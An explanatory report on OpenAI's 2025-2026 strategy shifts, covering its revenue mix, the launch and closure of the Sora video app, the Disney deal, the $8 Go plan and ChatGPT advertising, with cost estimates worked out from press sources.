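# OpenAI's changes of strategy, 2025 to 2026

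## What was OpenAI's business in 2025, and what changed afterwards?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and became widely known in November 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2025 its most visible new products were for consumers. It sold subscriptions to ChatGPT and offered a limited version for free. It also added a video app, a web browser and shopping inside ChatGPT, and planned a hardware device. During 2026 it closed or merged several of these products and focused on one combined application and on selling to companies. Business customers already brought in more than 40% of revenue in March 2026, as OpenAI (2026) reported when it announced a $122 billion funding round. By August their share had passed half, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

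### Where the income comes from

In a January 2026 essay, OpenAI's finance chief listed the company's sources of income as subscriptions for individuals and workplaces, charges to developers and, most recently, commerce and advertising (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*).

Individual subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for more use and better models. In early 2026 the two main plans were ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, and ChatGPT Pro, at $200, according to *After the Wave* (Xin, Zhang and Liang, 2026), a study of the Sora closure from a research centre at Fudan University. OpenAI had over 50 million subscribers in March 2026.

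Companies buy accounts for their employees, called "seats", and OpenAI has added charges that rise with the amount of work the software does. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI appoints Dali Rajic as Chief Revenue Officer* that more than two million businesses used OpenAI's products in August 2026, twice as many as a year earlier.

Developers also pay OpenAI to use its models through an application programming interface, or API. Their software sends a request to a model and receives the reply, so a shop's help desk or a programming tool can run on OpenAI's model under its own name. The bill depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026 the API processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

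OpenAI earned nothing from advertising in 2025 because it only began testing ads in early 2026. The ads appear beside conversations in the free version and the cheaper paid versions. Friar used "commerce" to mean income from helping people choose what to buy or where to go.

### Why a free user costs money

In March 2026 OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, so about one user in eighteen paid. In December it reported 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026).

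For most internet companies such a ratio is harmless, because showing a stored page to one more visitor costs almost nothing. A language model, however, calculates each answer afresh, token by token, on expensive chips, and longer answers take more calculation. Engineers call this work inference. Compute refers to the chips and data-centre capacity used for inference and for training new models.

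Suppose, for illustration, that an answer costs OpenAI half a cent and a free user asks five questions a day. That user costs 75 cents a month. Eleven such users cost $8.25 a month, about 41% of the $20 that the twelfth user pays.

The actual cost of serving free users is harder to find, because neither of the following figures separates them from paying users. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering its services, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, probably because of inference. *Can AI companies become profitable*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that inference cost $4 billion during the period when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model.

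In September 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's own models had helped cut the cost of serving answers by 20%. It also reported that people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. If every message took the same amount of computation, a user who sent 50% more messages would still cost about 20% more to serve than before, despite the lower cost per message.

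OpenAI has several reasons for paying this bill. One is its stated mission to benefit everyone. At Davos in January 2026, Friar defended advertising as a way to serve people beyond those "who can pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Free use also helps OpenAI sell to employers, because people who know ChatGPT from home need less persuading and training when their employer buys it. Advertisers also pay to reach a large audience of free users.

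Chips used for one product are also unavailable for others. According to Friar's January essay, OpenAI's compute, measured by the electricity it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar concluded that more compute would have brought in more money sooner. The figures are weak evidence for that, because a company that expects more customers also orders more chips. Still, if OpenAI's managers believe it, they will see a product that uses a lot of compute and earns little as lost sales elsewhere.

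### Three financial terms

Annualised revenue, also called run rate, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that earns $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December has revenue of $78 million for the year, but its annualised revenue in December is $144 million. The faster a company grows, the wider this gap becomes. For 2025 OpenAI gave an annualised figure of more than $20 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was $13.07 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, an article in a newsletter critical of the AI industry.

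A good season also distorts annualised revenue. In early December 2026, just after the Cyber Monday sales, Friar said ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in $3 billion on an annualised basis, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. In *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), EconoTimes rightly asked whether that pace would last.

Enterprise revenue is income from business customers, as opposed to individual subscribers and advertising. If a law firm buys 200 seats at $30 a month, the $6,000 is enterprise revenue. If one of its lawyers pays $20 for a personal plan and drafts contracts with it, that $20 is consumer revenue, though the work is the same. OpenAI's funding announcement treats API traffic as part of the enterprise side, along with use of Codex, its coding agent. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with tools,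 where a chatbot only answers questions.)

An adjusted operating loss is the cost of running a business minus its revenue, with some costs, such as pay in shares, left out. If a company has revenue of $100 million and operating costs of $160 million, including $20 million of pay in shares, its operating loss is $60 million and its adjusted operating loss is $40 million. The reason for leaving out pay in shares is that it uses no cash. But it does shrink the owners' stakes, and leaving out costs always makes the loss look smaller. A net loss differs from both figures because it also includes items from outside the running of the business, such as interest.

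### The foundation and the company

A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and reorganised it in October 2025. Since then the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. After the reorganisation the foundation held a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The foundation controls the company through its right to appoint and replace the directors, so its control does not depend on this minority stake.

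OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone*, its account of the change, that this arrangement keeps the mission at the centre. But the Associated Press described the company as only "technically" under a nonprofit's control, in *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), published by Fortune. That article covered OpenAI's announcement on June 8, 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. In August, Friar told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

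### The people

Five executives recur in the events of these two years. Their roles are as of December 2026.

- Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive.
- Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president, and since the spring of 2026 has also run the product side.
- Fidji Simo was chief executive of applications and Altman's deputy, went on medical leave in April 2026 and left in July.
- Sarah Friar is the chief financial officer.
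- Denise Dresser, a former head of the workplace messaging company Slack, became chief revenue officer in December 2025 and lost the post in August 2026.

Two of these changes gave Brockman control of more of the company. Brockman first stood in for Simo, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported on April 3, then took over the ChatGPT business in July, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Simo stayed on as an adviser. Brockman also told Dresser by phone that the job was over, eight months after it began, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Dresser's successor is Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a source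 as saying that Brockman wanted a team able to overtake Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in sales to businesses.

### The changes of direction, by date

A direction change is a public or reported decision that moves OpenAI's people, compute or money from one line of business to another. The table labels the end of a product a "closure" if OpenAI stops offering what the product did, and an "absorption" if that function moves into another OpenAI product. "Superapp" is OpenAI's name for a single application that combines ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing. OpenAI used the name Sora for a video model, which it first showed in February 2024, and later for an app.

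| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Stargate data-centre project | New priority |
| First half of 2025 | Plan for a consumer device with the designer Jony Ive | New priority |
| September 2025 | Sora video app | Launch |
| September 2025 | Purchases inside ChatGPT | Launch |
| October 2025 | Atlas web browser | Launch |
| December 2025 | "Code red": improving ChatGPT comes before other projects | New priority |
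| Early 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT, at first as a test | Launch |
| February 2026 | Frontier, a platform on which companies build and supervise agents | Launch |
| By March 2026 | Consumer device: no shipping before February 2027 | Postponement |
| Mid-March 2026 | Coding and business users come first | New priority |
| March 24, 2026 | End of the Sora app | Closure |
| March 24, 2026 | Shopping in ChatGPT: browsing products in place of handling purchases | New priority |
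| March 31, 2026 | Plan for the superapp | New priority |
| April 8, 2026 | Public statement of the business strategy | New priority |
| July 9, 2026 | ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks | Launch |
| Between April and December 2026 | Atlas browser into the superapp | Absorption |
| November 2026 | Push into cybersecurity | New priority |
| December 3, 2026 | Revenue replaces weekly users as the main measure | New priority |

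The last entry is based on a memo from Brockman to staff. Bloomberg obtained the memo, and *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarised it.

The entries from mid-March to April 8 are part of one change of strategy, usually called the April 2026 refocus, although OpenAI decided on it in March. In mid-March, Simo told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. The press reported the remarks within days, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* connected them with the end of Sora the following week. OpenAI itself made the superapp public on March 31, as part of its funding announcement.

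On April 8, Dresser (2026) published the full version of the message Simo had given staff in March. *The next phase of enterprise AI* presented Frontier and the superapp as two halves of one plan, in which Frontier would manage all of a company's agents and employees would work in the superapp. Simo had by then been on leave for several days.

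## Why did OpenAI launch the Sora video app and close it six months later?

Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, was the first product OpenAI closed under its new strategy. OpenAI launched the app on September 30, 2025, hoping to build a social network around its video model. The number of users peaked soon after the launch, then roughly halved. Each video took a lot of computing power, and by March 2026 OpenAI wanted that power for coding and business products.

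### From research model to social app

Sora began as a research project by Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, who joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that simulate the physical world by generating video from text. OpenAI showed their first results in February 2024 and released the model to the public that December (Jin and Toonkel, 2026, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, Wall Street Journal). By then OpenAI had lost much of its lead. Runway, Luma, Kling and Minimax had already released strong video generators, and Sora's reception was mixed, according to VentureBeat (2026).

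The app ran on a new model, Sora 2, which added sound and dialogue and followed the laws of physics more closely. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives the example of a missed basketball shot. In videos from older models, the ball might move into the hoop anyway, while in Sora 2's it bounced off the backboard. OpenAI presented the improvement in physics as a step towards AI that understands the physical world, and the app as an enjoyable way to use the technology along the way.

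The app looked much like TikTok. A user typed a description, waited a few minutes and received a ten-second clip. Other users could watch the clip in a feed and make their own versions of it. Users could also put themselves in videos with a feature that OpenAI called "cameos" at the launch and later "characters". They first recorded their face and voice in a short video, which the app used to check their identity and copy their appearance. They and anyone they allowed could then place their likeness in any scene. The user could withdraw the permission or remove a video at any time.

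Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) called the app OpenAI's biggest attempt so far to make its tools social. AP (2026) described the aim as winning the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. In its launch post, however, OpenAI said that its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing power, and that it was not designing the feed to maximise the time people spent on it.

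The evidence is stronger for the social ambition than for the advertising motive. Jin and Toonkel reported that Altman wanted OpenAI to reshape popular culture. In early 2025 Altman had also asked Parag Agrawal, a former chief executive of Twitter, to advise an OpenAI team working on a separate social network. AP gave no source for the advertising motive, and when OpenAI began testing ads in 2026, it put them in ChatGPT.

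Peebles gave a different reason in *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He said OpenAI preferred to release the technology early so that society could adapt before more powerful versions arrived.

Competition for researchers may have helped the project too. In 2025 Meta tried to hire Peebles, and OpenAI responded with a raise. Soon afterwards Peebles took charge of training the new video model and creating the app, according to Jin and Toonkel. OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each team had. Sora's share surprised some of them, because video tools earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. When employees tried the app in late September, some feared that a social network built around engagement would hurt OpenAI's brand, and others worried about safety.

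### Copyright and deepfakes

OpenAI first told Hollywood studios and agencies that they would have to opt out to keep their characters out of Sora, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Sora app is struggling after its stellar launch* (2026). In the app's first days, users made whole episodes of *South Park* and videos of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking drugs and Altman barbecuing a Pikachu, according to Futurism's *Sora Losers*. The studios protested, and OpenAI soon changed the rule so that characters could appear only if their owners opted in.

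The new filters annoyed users who had come for such videos. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without getting a content violation error.

A second dispute concerned the use of real people's likenesses. Users could give or refuse consent for their own faces, but videos soon showed dead public figures, who could not consent, doing outlandish things. They included Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers. According to AP, OpenAI restricted such videos only after family estates and an actors' union protested. It removed King's likeness after his estate complained. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reported that OpenAI also stopped users from creating celebrities' faces or voices without their express consent.

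Some critics thought the harm would outlast the app. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quoted Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness, who argued that Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure whether a video in their feed was real, even when it showed a war.

MacRumors and TechCrunch both thought that the restrictions made Sora less appealing. That is plausible, but OpenAI tightened the rules in early October and monthly downloads kept rising until November. The restrictions may have put people off from the start while new users, for instance on Android phones, hid the effect for a few weeks.

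### What the download figures show

People downloaded the iPhone app more than a million times in five days, even though new users needed an invitation, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Sora App Is A Massive Hit*. It topped Apple's US app chart. The monthly figures below are estimates by Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores, and were published in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. The February figure is from Sacra's *Why Sora failed*.

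| Month | Downloads (millions) | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 | – |
| October 2025 | 2.5 | – |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | +28% |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | −31% |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | −45% |
| February 2026 | about 1 | about −17% |

Sacra put the November peak slightly higher, at about 3.3 million downloads. On its figures, monthly downloads fell about 70% in three months. December is usually a good month for apps because people get new phones as presents, so a fall of almost a third that month was a bad sign.

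The monthly split is approximate. Half a million downloads is high for September, since the app came out on the last day of the month and TechCrunch reported only that it passed 100,000 installs on its first day. The total is more reliable, at least in that the first five months add up to 9.6 million, which matches TechCrunch's total.

Downloads measure how many people try an app, not what share of them keep using it (retention). Suppose one app gains a million downloads every month, but everybody deletes it after a week. Another gains a million downloads in its first month and none afterwards, but everybody keeps using it. The first app looks far better in a download chart, although it never has more than a few hundred thousand users at a time. So Sora could in principle have kept a loyal audience even as its downloads fell.

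The few available user counts make that unlikely. According to data from Similarweb, another tracking company, reported by Jin and Toonkel, the number of users peaked at roughly a million soon after the launch and was less than 500,000 in later months. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described these as daily users. If so, at most about one download in nineteen led to someone still using the app on a typical day. Sacra estimated about five million monthly users. Both numbers can be right if most people opened the app only occasionally.

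Measuring retention properly would mean following the people who joined in a given week and counting how many were still active a month later. OpenAI has that data but declined to give usage figures for Sora, according to Particle.news' *Sora's Compute Bill May Be $15 Million a Day, Analysts Estimate*. The app did not display engagement totals either, so Sherwood News looked at Instagram and YouTube accounts that reposted Sora videos. Those accounts' most successful posts all dated from the first week or two after the launch.

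TechCrunch suggested several reasons for the decline. Google's Gemini app and Meta's AI video feed were competing for the same people, the copyright rules had removed popular characters, and many users did not want even their friends to make videos with their faces. The last reason would have hurt OpenAI's plan most, because the social side of the app was built around friends making videos of each other.

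### Why video costs so much more than text

A language model writes an answer of perhaps a few hundred tokens, one at a time. A ten-second video at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, which must be consistent so that a face stays the same and a ball continues along its path. A model of Sora's type divides the whole clip into small patches, each covering part of the picture for a short time. It starts from random noise and refines all the patches together in many passes. In each pass it compares patches with one another, so doubling the length of a clip more than doubles the computation.

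Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated for Forbes that a ten-second clip costs about $1.30 to generate. Mathivanan assumed that a clip takes 40 minutes on one graphics chip, or about ten minutes on four, and that renting a chip costs just under $2 an hour. Windows Central reproduced the calculation.

According to AI CERTs, Forbes then multiplied the $1.30 by 11.3 million videos a day to get about $15 million a day, or $5.4 billion a year. Many outlets repeated the figure, but the number of videos was a guess. It was based on an estimated 4.5 million users, which works out to about 2.5 videos a day per user. But 4.5 million was close to the highest estimate of the app's total downloads by the end of October, and many people who download an app soon stop using it.

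With Similarweb's peak of one million users and everything else unchanged, the cost comes to about $3.3 million a day. With 500,000 users, it is about $1.6 million. These estimates are also rough, because people who keep using an app probably make more videos than the average downloader. But they are much closer to the other published figure, a loss of roughly $1 million a day, which one unnamed person gave to Jin and Toonkel.

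OpenAI has confirmed none of these amounts, but it did publish prices. Developers paid $1 for a ten-second clip from Sora 2 and $3 for one from the better Sora 2 Pro. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI limited app users to 30 free videos a day and sold ten more for about $4, or 40 cents each. If Mathivanan was right, OpenAI lost 90 cents on every extra clip it sold in the app. Peebles conceded in a post on October 30 that the economics were a problem, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*.

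The app brought in little money to offset its costs. TechCrunch reported that users had spent $1.4 million in it by late January 2026, including $540,000 in December and $367,000 in January. January's spending comes to about $12,000 a day. These figures exclude developers' payments and the ChatGPT subscriptions that gave access to longer and sharper videos. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, subscriptions were Sora's main source of revenue, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people subscribed for the videos.

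Sora's loss of $1 million a day was equivalent to $365 million a year, about 5% of the $7.5 billion OpenAI spent on delivering all its services in 2025. OpenAI could have kept covering the loss if the app had been growing.

### The Disney agreement

OpenAI's main attempt to rescue Sora was a deal with Disney, announced on December 11, 2025. Disney's statement describes a three-year licence for more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. Fans could have used them in Sora videos, and Disney planned to show a selection of the videos on its streaming service, Disney+. The licence did not cover actors' faces or voices. Disney also agreed to build products on OpenAI's models and to give its employees ChatGPT.

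Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licence fee. Together with Disney's statement, this probably means that OpenAI was paying for the characters with warrants, while Disney's $1 billion would have gone to OpenAI. OpenAI would then have gained famous characters without spending cash, and Disney would have profited if OpenAI's value rose.

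The deal also addressed the copyright dispute by giving OpenAI permission to use the kind of characters that users had earlier used without asking. Disney was also showing other AI companies that it expected payment. Jin and Toonkel reported that the day before the announcement, Disney had sent Google a letter accusing the company of infringing its copyrights on a massive scale.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI could train its models on Disney's films. DeepLearning.AI's article describes such training as part of the deal, while the radio station 92.9 The Wave reported that the agreement prohibited it. Disney's statement does not mention training.

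The announcement did not raise Sora's downloads or spending, according to TechCrunch. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the companies did not expect the characters to be available until early 2026. In February Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, was still telling investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. OpenAI was also testing a version of Sora for companies, which Disney hoped to use from the spring for marketing and special effects.

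Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before OpenAI announced it. The deal announced in December had depended on final contracts, which the two companies never completed, and no money changed hands, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2026). Disney said it respected the decision. By the end of March it was talking to more than a dozen other partners about AI tools, while its relationship with OpenAI was effectively dormant. The lost investment was small for OpenAI. A week after announcing Sora's closure, it disclosed a funding round more than a hundred times as large.

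### How the closure went

OpenAI was still improving Sora less than a week before it announced the closure. On March 12 it began letting developers generate longer, sharper clips, and on March 19 it added a video editor to the app, according to TechInformed (2026). On March 24, shortly after the Wall Street Journal reported the plan (Fortune, 2026), OpenAI announced the closure in a four-sentence post that gave no dates.

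OpenAI later published the details in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The app and website closed on April 26, 2026, and developers were to lose access on September 24. Users could export their videos before OpenAI deleted their data, and could use leftover credits on Codex. Because the developer version would run for five more months, OpenAI could not free all of Sora's chips in April.

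Besides closing the app, OpenAI decided against offering video generation in ChatGPT, Axios reported, so the feature did not move to another product.

### OpenAI's reason and the reported ones

OpenAI explained the closure briefly in public. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that "as we focus and compute demand grows," the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world, now to help robots. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was giving its computing power to the work with the most long-term economic value. In a note to employees, Altman praised their willingness to make "difficult trade-offs".

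Jin and Toonkel report the same reasons and add some that OpenAI left out. OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it, a market where Anthropic was ahead. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so executives were examining costs more critically. Sora's usage had stopped growing by the end of 2025.

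At first OpenAI meant to keep selling video through ChatGPT. The Sora team was about to train a new model for that purpose, but OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled the training. It then decided to give up video generation altogether.

Tangermann concluded in *Slopped Out*, based on the Journal's report, that the shortage of chips had ended Sora, rather than the bills or the legal risks. The legal risks look secondary, because OpenAI had already tightened its rules and found a studio willing to license its characters. But the bills and the shortage are hard to separate, since most of the bill was for chips. At Mathivanan's price of $2 an hour per chip, $1 million a day pays for about 20,000 chips running around the clock. OpenAI could use those chips for Codex instead, and it expected business customers to pay more for that.

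The cancelled training of a new video model probably mattered more than the app's daily loss. Training it would have taken many chips just as OpenAI needed them for Spud. The app's running costs cannot be the whole explanation, because Sora needed fewer chips as its audience shrank and made fewer videos.

OpenAI's statements do not mention Sora's falling usage, but it must have contributed to the decision to close the app. OpenAI kept the free version of ChatGPT, which also uses chips, but ChatGPT was still gaining users, some of whom became subscribers, while Sora was not growing and brought in little income.

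Sacra's analysis describes the advantages of OpenAI's competitors. Three of the strongest makers of video models own large video services: ByteDance has TikTok, Google has YouTube and Kuaishou has Kwai. These services give them enormous amounts of new video to train on every day and show them which videos people like. OpenAI had to obtain material through deals with companies such as Shutterstock. People also tended to watch Sora's videos on TikTok and Instagram, where the views benefited OpenAI's rivals. By the time of the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th among video models tested by Artificial Analysis, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. This helps to explain why OpenAI did not want to pay for another model, since even a better one would have had to win viewers from companies that already had large audiences.

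### Has Sora come back?

OpenAI had not brought back a video product by mid-October 2026. Its launch page for Sora 2 has a notice that the product is no longer available, with a link to making still images in ChatGPT.

The Sora model may return through another company. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles, who had left OpenAI, was starting a video company with Katzenberg, a former Hollywood studio head, and that the company planned to train its own models for filmmakers. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported a plan to bring back the model that OpenAI had dropped.

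According to a summary in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, OpenAI was negotiating to let the new company adapt Sora and sell it as software or a service for professional filmmakers, in return for shares in the company. The two sides had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it independently. Neither had commented publicly.

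## How has OpenAI tried to earn money from people who use ChatGPT for free?

OpenAI could stop Sora's losses by closing the app, but it wanted to keep the free version of ChatGPT, where many of its subscribers start. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it introduced a cheaper subscription, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, and advertising. It also announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults. In December 2026 OpenAI still had the cheaper subscription and the ads. By then it had changed the shopping feature so that people pay through the shops' own checkouts, and it had shelved the adult content before launch.

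### How many people pay?

OpenAI first announced 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to Search Engine Land. It had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* cites stronger competition as a reason for the delay. Growth then picked up, and by September 29 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

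Paying subscribers appeared to double to 100 million between February and December partly because OpenAI counted them differently. Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the December figure includes business plans and the February figure does not. Adding February's 9 million paying business users to its 50 million individual subscribers gives 59 million, or about one user in fifteen, compared with one in twelve in December. That is still a clear improvement, provided OpenAI counted business users the same way both times.

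The number of free users also rose, from about 840 million to 1.1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI gained about 200 million free users and 22 million paying ones (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, summarising a report by The Information), or about nine new free users for each new paying one.

### The $8 subscription

ChatGPT Go is a subscription for people who find $20 a month too expensive. OpenAI introduced it abroad in August 2025 and brought it to the United States in January 2026 for $8 a month. Subscribers get more messages, image creation and file uploads than free users, but they also see ads.

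OpenAI expected Go, its $8 plan, to change its consumer business completely. For three years, most of its revenue had come from $20 subscriptions (Muppidi, *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*). It forecast that Go would have 112 million subscribers by the end of 2026, about 36 times as many as before, while Plus subscribers would fall by 80% to about 9 million (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M*, 2026).

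The forecast implies that subscription income would grow much more slowly than the number of subscribers. Before the change, about 45 million Plus and 3 million Go subscribers would have paid roughly $925 million a month at US prices. The forecast subscribers, two and a half times as many, would pay about $1.08 billion, only 16% more. Much of the benefit of Go would therefore have to come from showing its subscribers ads.

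OpenAI will probably miss the forecast of 122 million consumer subscribers, since it had only a little over 100 million in December, including business users. Consumer revenue rose 20% in the third quarter, according to 孙, while the number of paying users rose by roughly 28%, which suggests a shift to cheaper plans. The comparison is imperfect because the count of paying users includes businesses, and people who joined late in the quarter had paid for only a few weeks.

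### How the ads work

Altman once called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and said OpenAI would use them only as a "last resort", as Landymore recalled in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). OpenAI briefly postponed its work on advertising during the "code red" of December 2025. On January 16, 2026, Simo announced the ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and the first appeared in the United States on February 9.

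Landymore considers this a broken promise. Altman had left room for ads, so "promise" may be too strong, but the ads do not seem to have been a last resort, because Simo described OpenAI's subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong" in the January announcement.

In its first test, OpenAI showed ads only to logged-in adults using the free version or Go. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI matched ads submitted by advertisers with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user had reacted to before. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. If several ads fitted, OpenAI showed the most relevant first. The ad appeared below the answer with a "sponsored" label.

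OpenAI did not show ads to users it believed to be under 18 or in conversations about health, mental health or politics. It said that ads did not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers could not read conversations. Free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

Anthropic used the dispute to promote Claude. In commercials during the Super Bowl, the most-watched television event in the United States, it mocked ads in chatbots and promised to keep them out of Claude. Anthropic gave up little revenue by making that promise, because it earns most of its money from companies and has far fewer free users to pay for.

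At first, advertisers received little data about how their ads performed, and OpenAI sometimes showed too few ads to spend their budgets, according to OMR's *Video, Shopping, Ads*. OpenAI hired David Dugan, a former Meta executive, to lead ad sales. In May it opened Ads Manager, which let small businesses buy ads without going through a salesperson or an agency.

By the end of August, ads were running in more than 40 countries, and OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers. In most campaigns, advertisers now paid for each click or aimed for a result such as a sale, OpenAI wrote in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). To measure sales, an advertiser adds tracking code, known as a pixel, to its website. The pixel reports when someone who came from an ad buys something. OpenAI's privacy rules limit what advertisers learn about users, but OpenAI also learns from the pixel what users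 do on other companies' websites.

### How much do the ads bring in?

OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue passed $100 million within six weeks of the first ads, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). It reached $1 billion by the end of August and $3 billion in early December, during the holiday season.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI told investors it projected ad revenue of $2.5 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027, $25 billion for 2028, $53 billion for 2029 and $100 billion for 2030. The 2030 figure assumes 2.75 billion weekly users.

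OpenAI's 2026 target is $2.5 billion in ad revenue over the whole year. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* described the August figure as bringing that target closer, but the figure is an annualized pace. If advertising grew steadily between the published figures and stayed at an annualized pace of $3 billion through December, OpenAI would earn about $0.9 billion from ads in 2026, a little over a third of the target. To reach $11 billion in 2027, its average pace that year would have to be almost four times the December pace.

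Dividing ad revenue by weekly users shows how little each user brings in so far.

| Date | Ad revenue, annualised | Weekly users | Ad revenue per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $0.1 billion | 0.9 billion | $0.11 |
| August 2026 | $1 billion | just over 1 billion | about $1 |
| December 2026 | $3 billion | 1.2 billion | $2.50 |
| 2030, OpenAI's projection | $100 billion (whole year) | 2.75 billion | $36 |

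These averages are only a rough guide because they include people who never see an ad, such as Plus subscribers and, in March, everyone outside the United States. By this measure, OpenAI would have to earn almost 15 times as much per user in 2030 as in December 2026, while more than doubling its audience.

The December figure of $2.50 a year is about 21 cents a month. If a free user costs 75 cents a month, or $9 a year, as in the earlier illustration, ads cover a little over a quarter of that cost. One Go subscriber in the United States pays as much in a year as ads bring in from 38 average users.

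Advertising is also a small part of OpenAI's business. At the August pace, it would bring in $250 million a quarter. That is 2.5% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported as $10 billion.

In March, fewer than 20% of free and Go users saw an ad on a given day, although about 85% were eligible, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026). If that is right, OpenAI could earn much more by showing ads to its existing users more often.

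Each ad may also be worth more than one on a social network. Axios noted that Meta has to guess what people want from what they read and click, while ChatGPT's users often describe it in detail. OpenAI's own evidence is thin. It cited one online shop that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ads. A shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar in sales after paying for the goods would get back only 90 cents for each dollar of ads.

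### Do ads pay for free access or weaken trust?

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that somebody has to pay for the free version. Without ads, it would have to limit free users more strictly or cover their costs with money from subscribers and investors. Stricter limits would mostly affect people who cannot afford a subscription. OpenAI lets free users choose between ads and fewer messages, which makes the exchange fairly clear.

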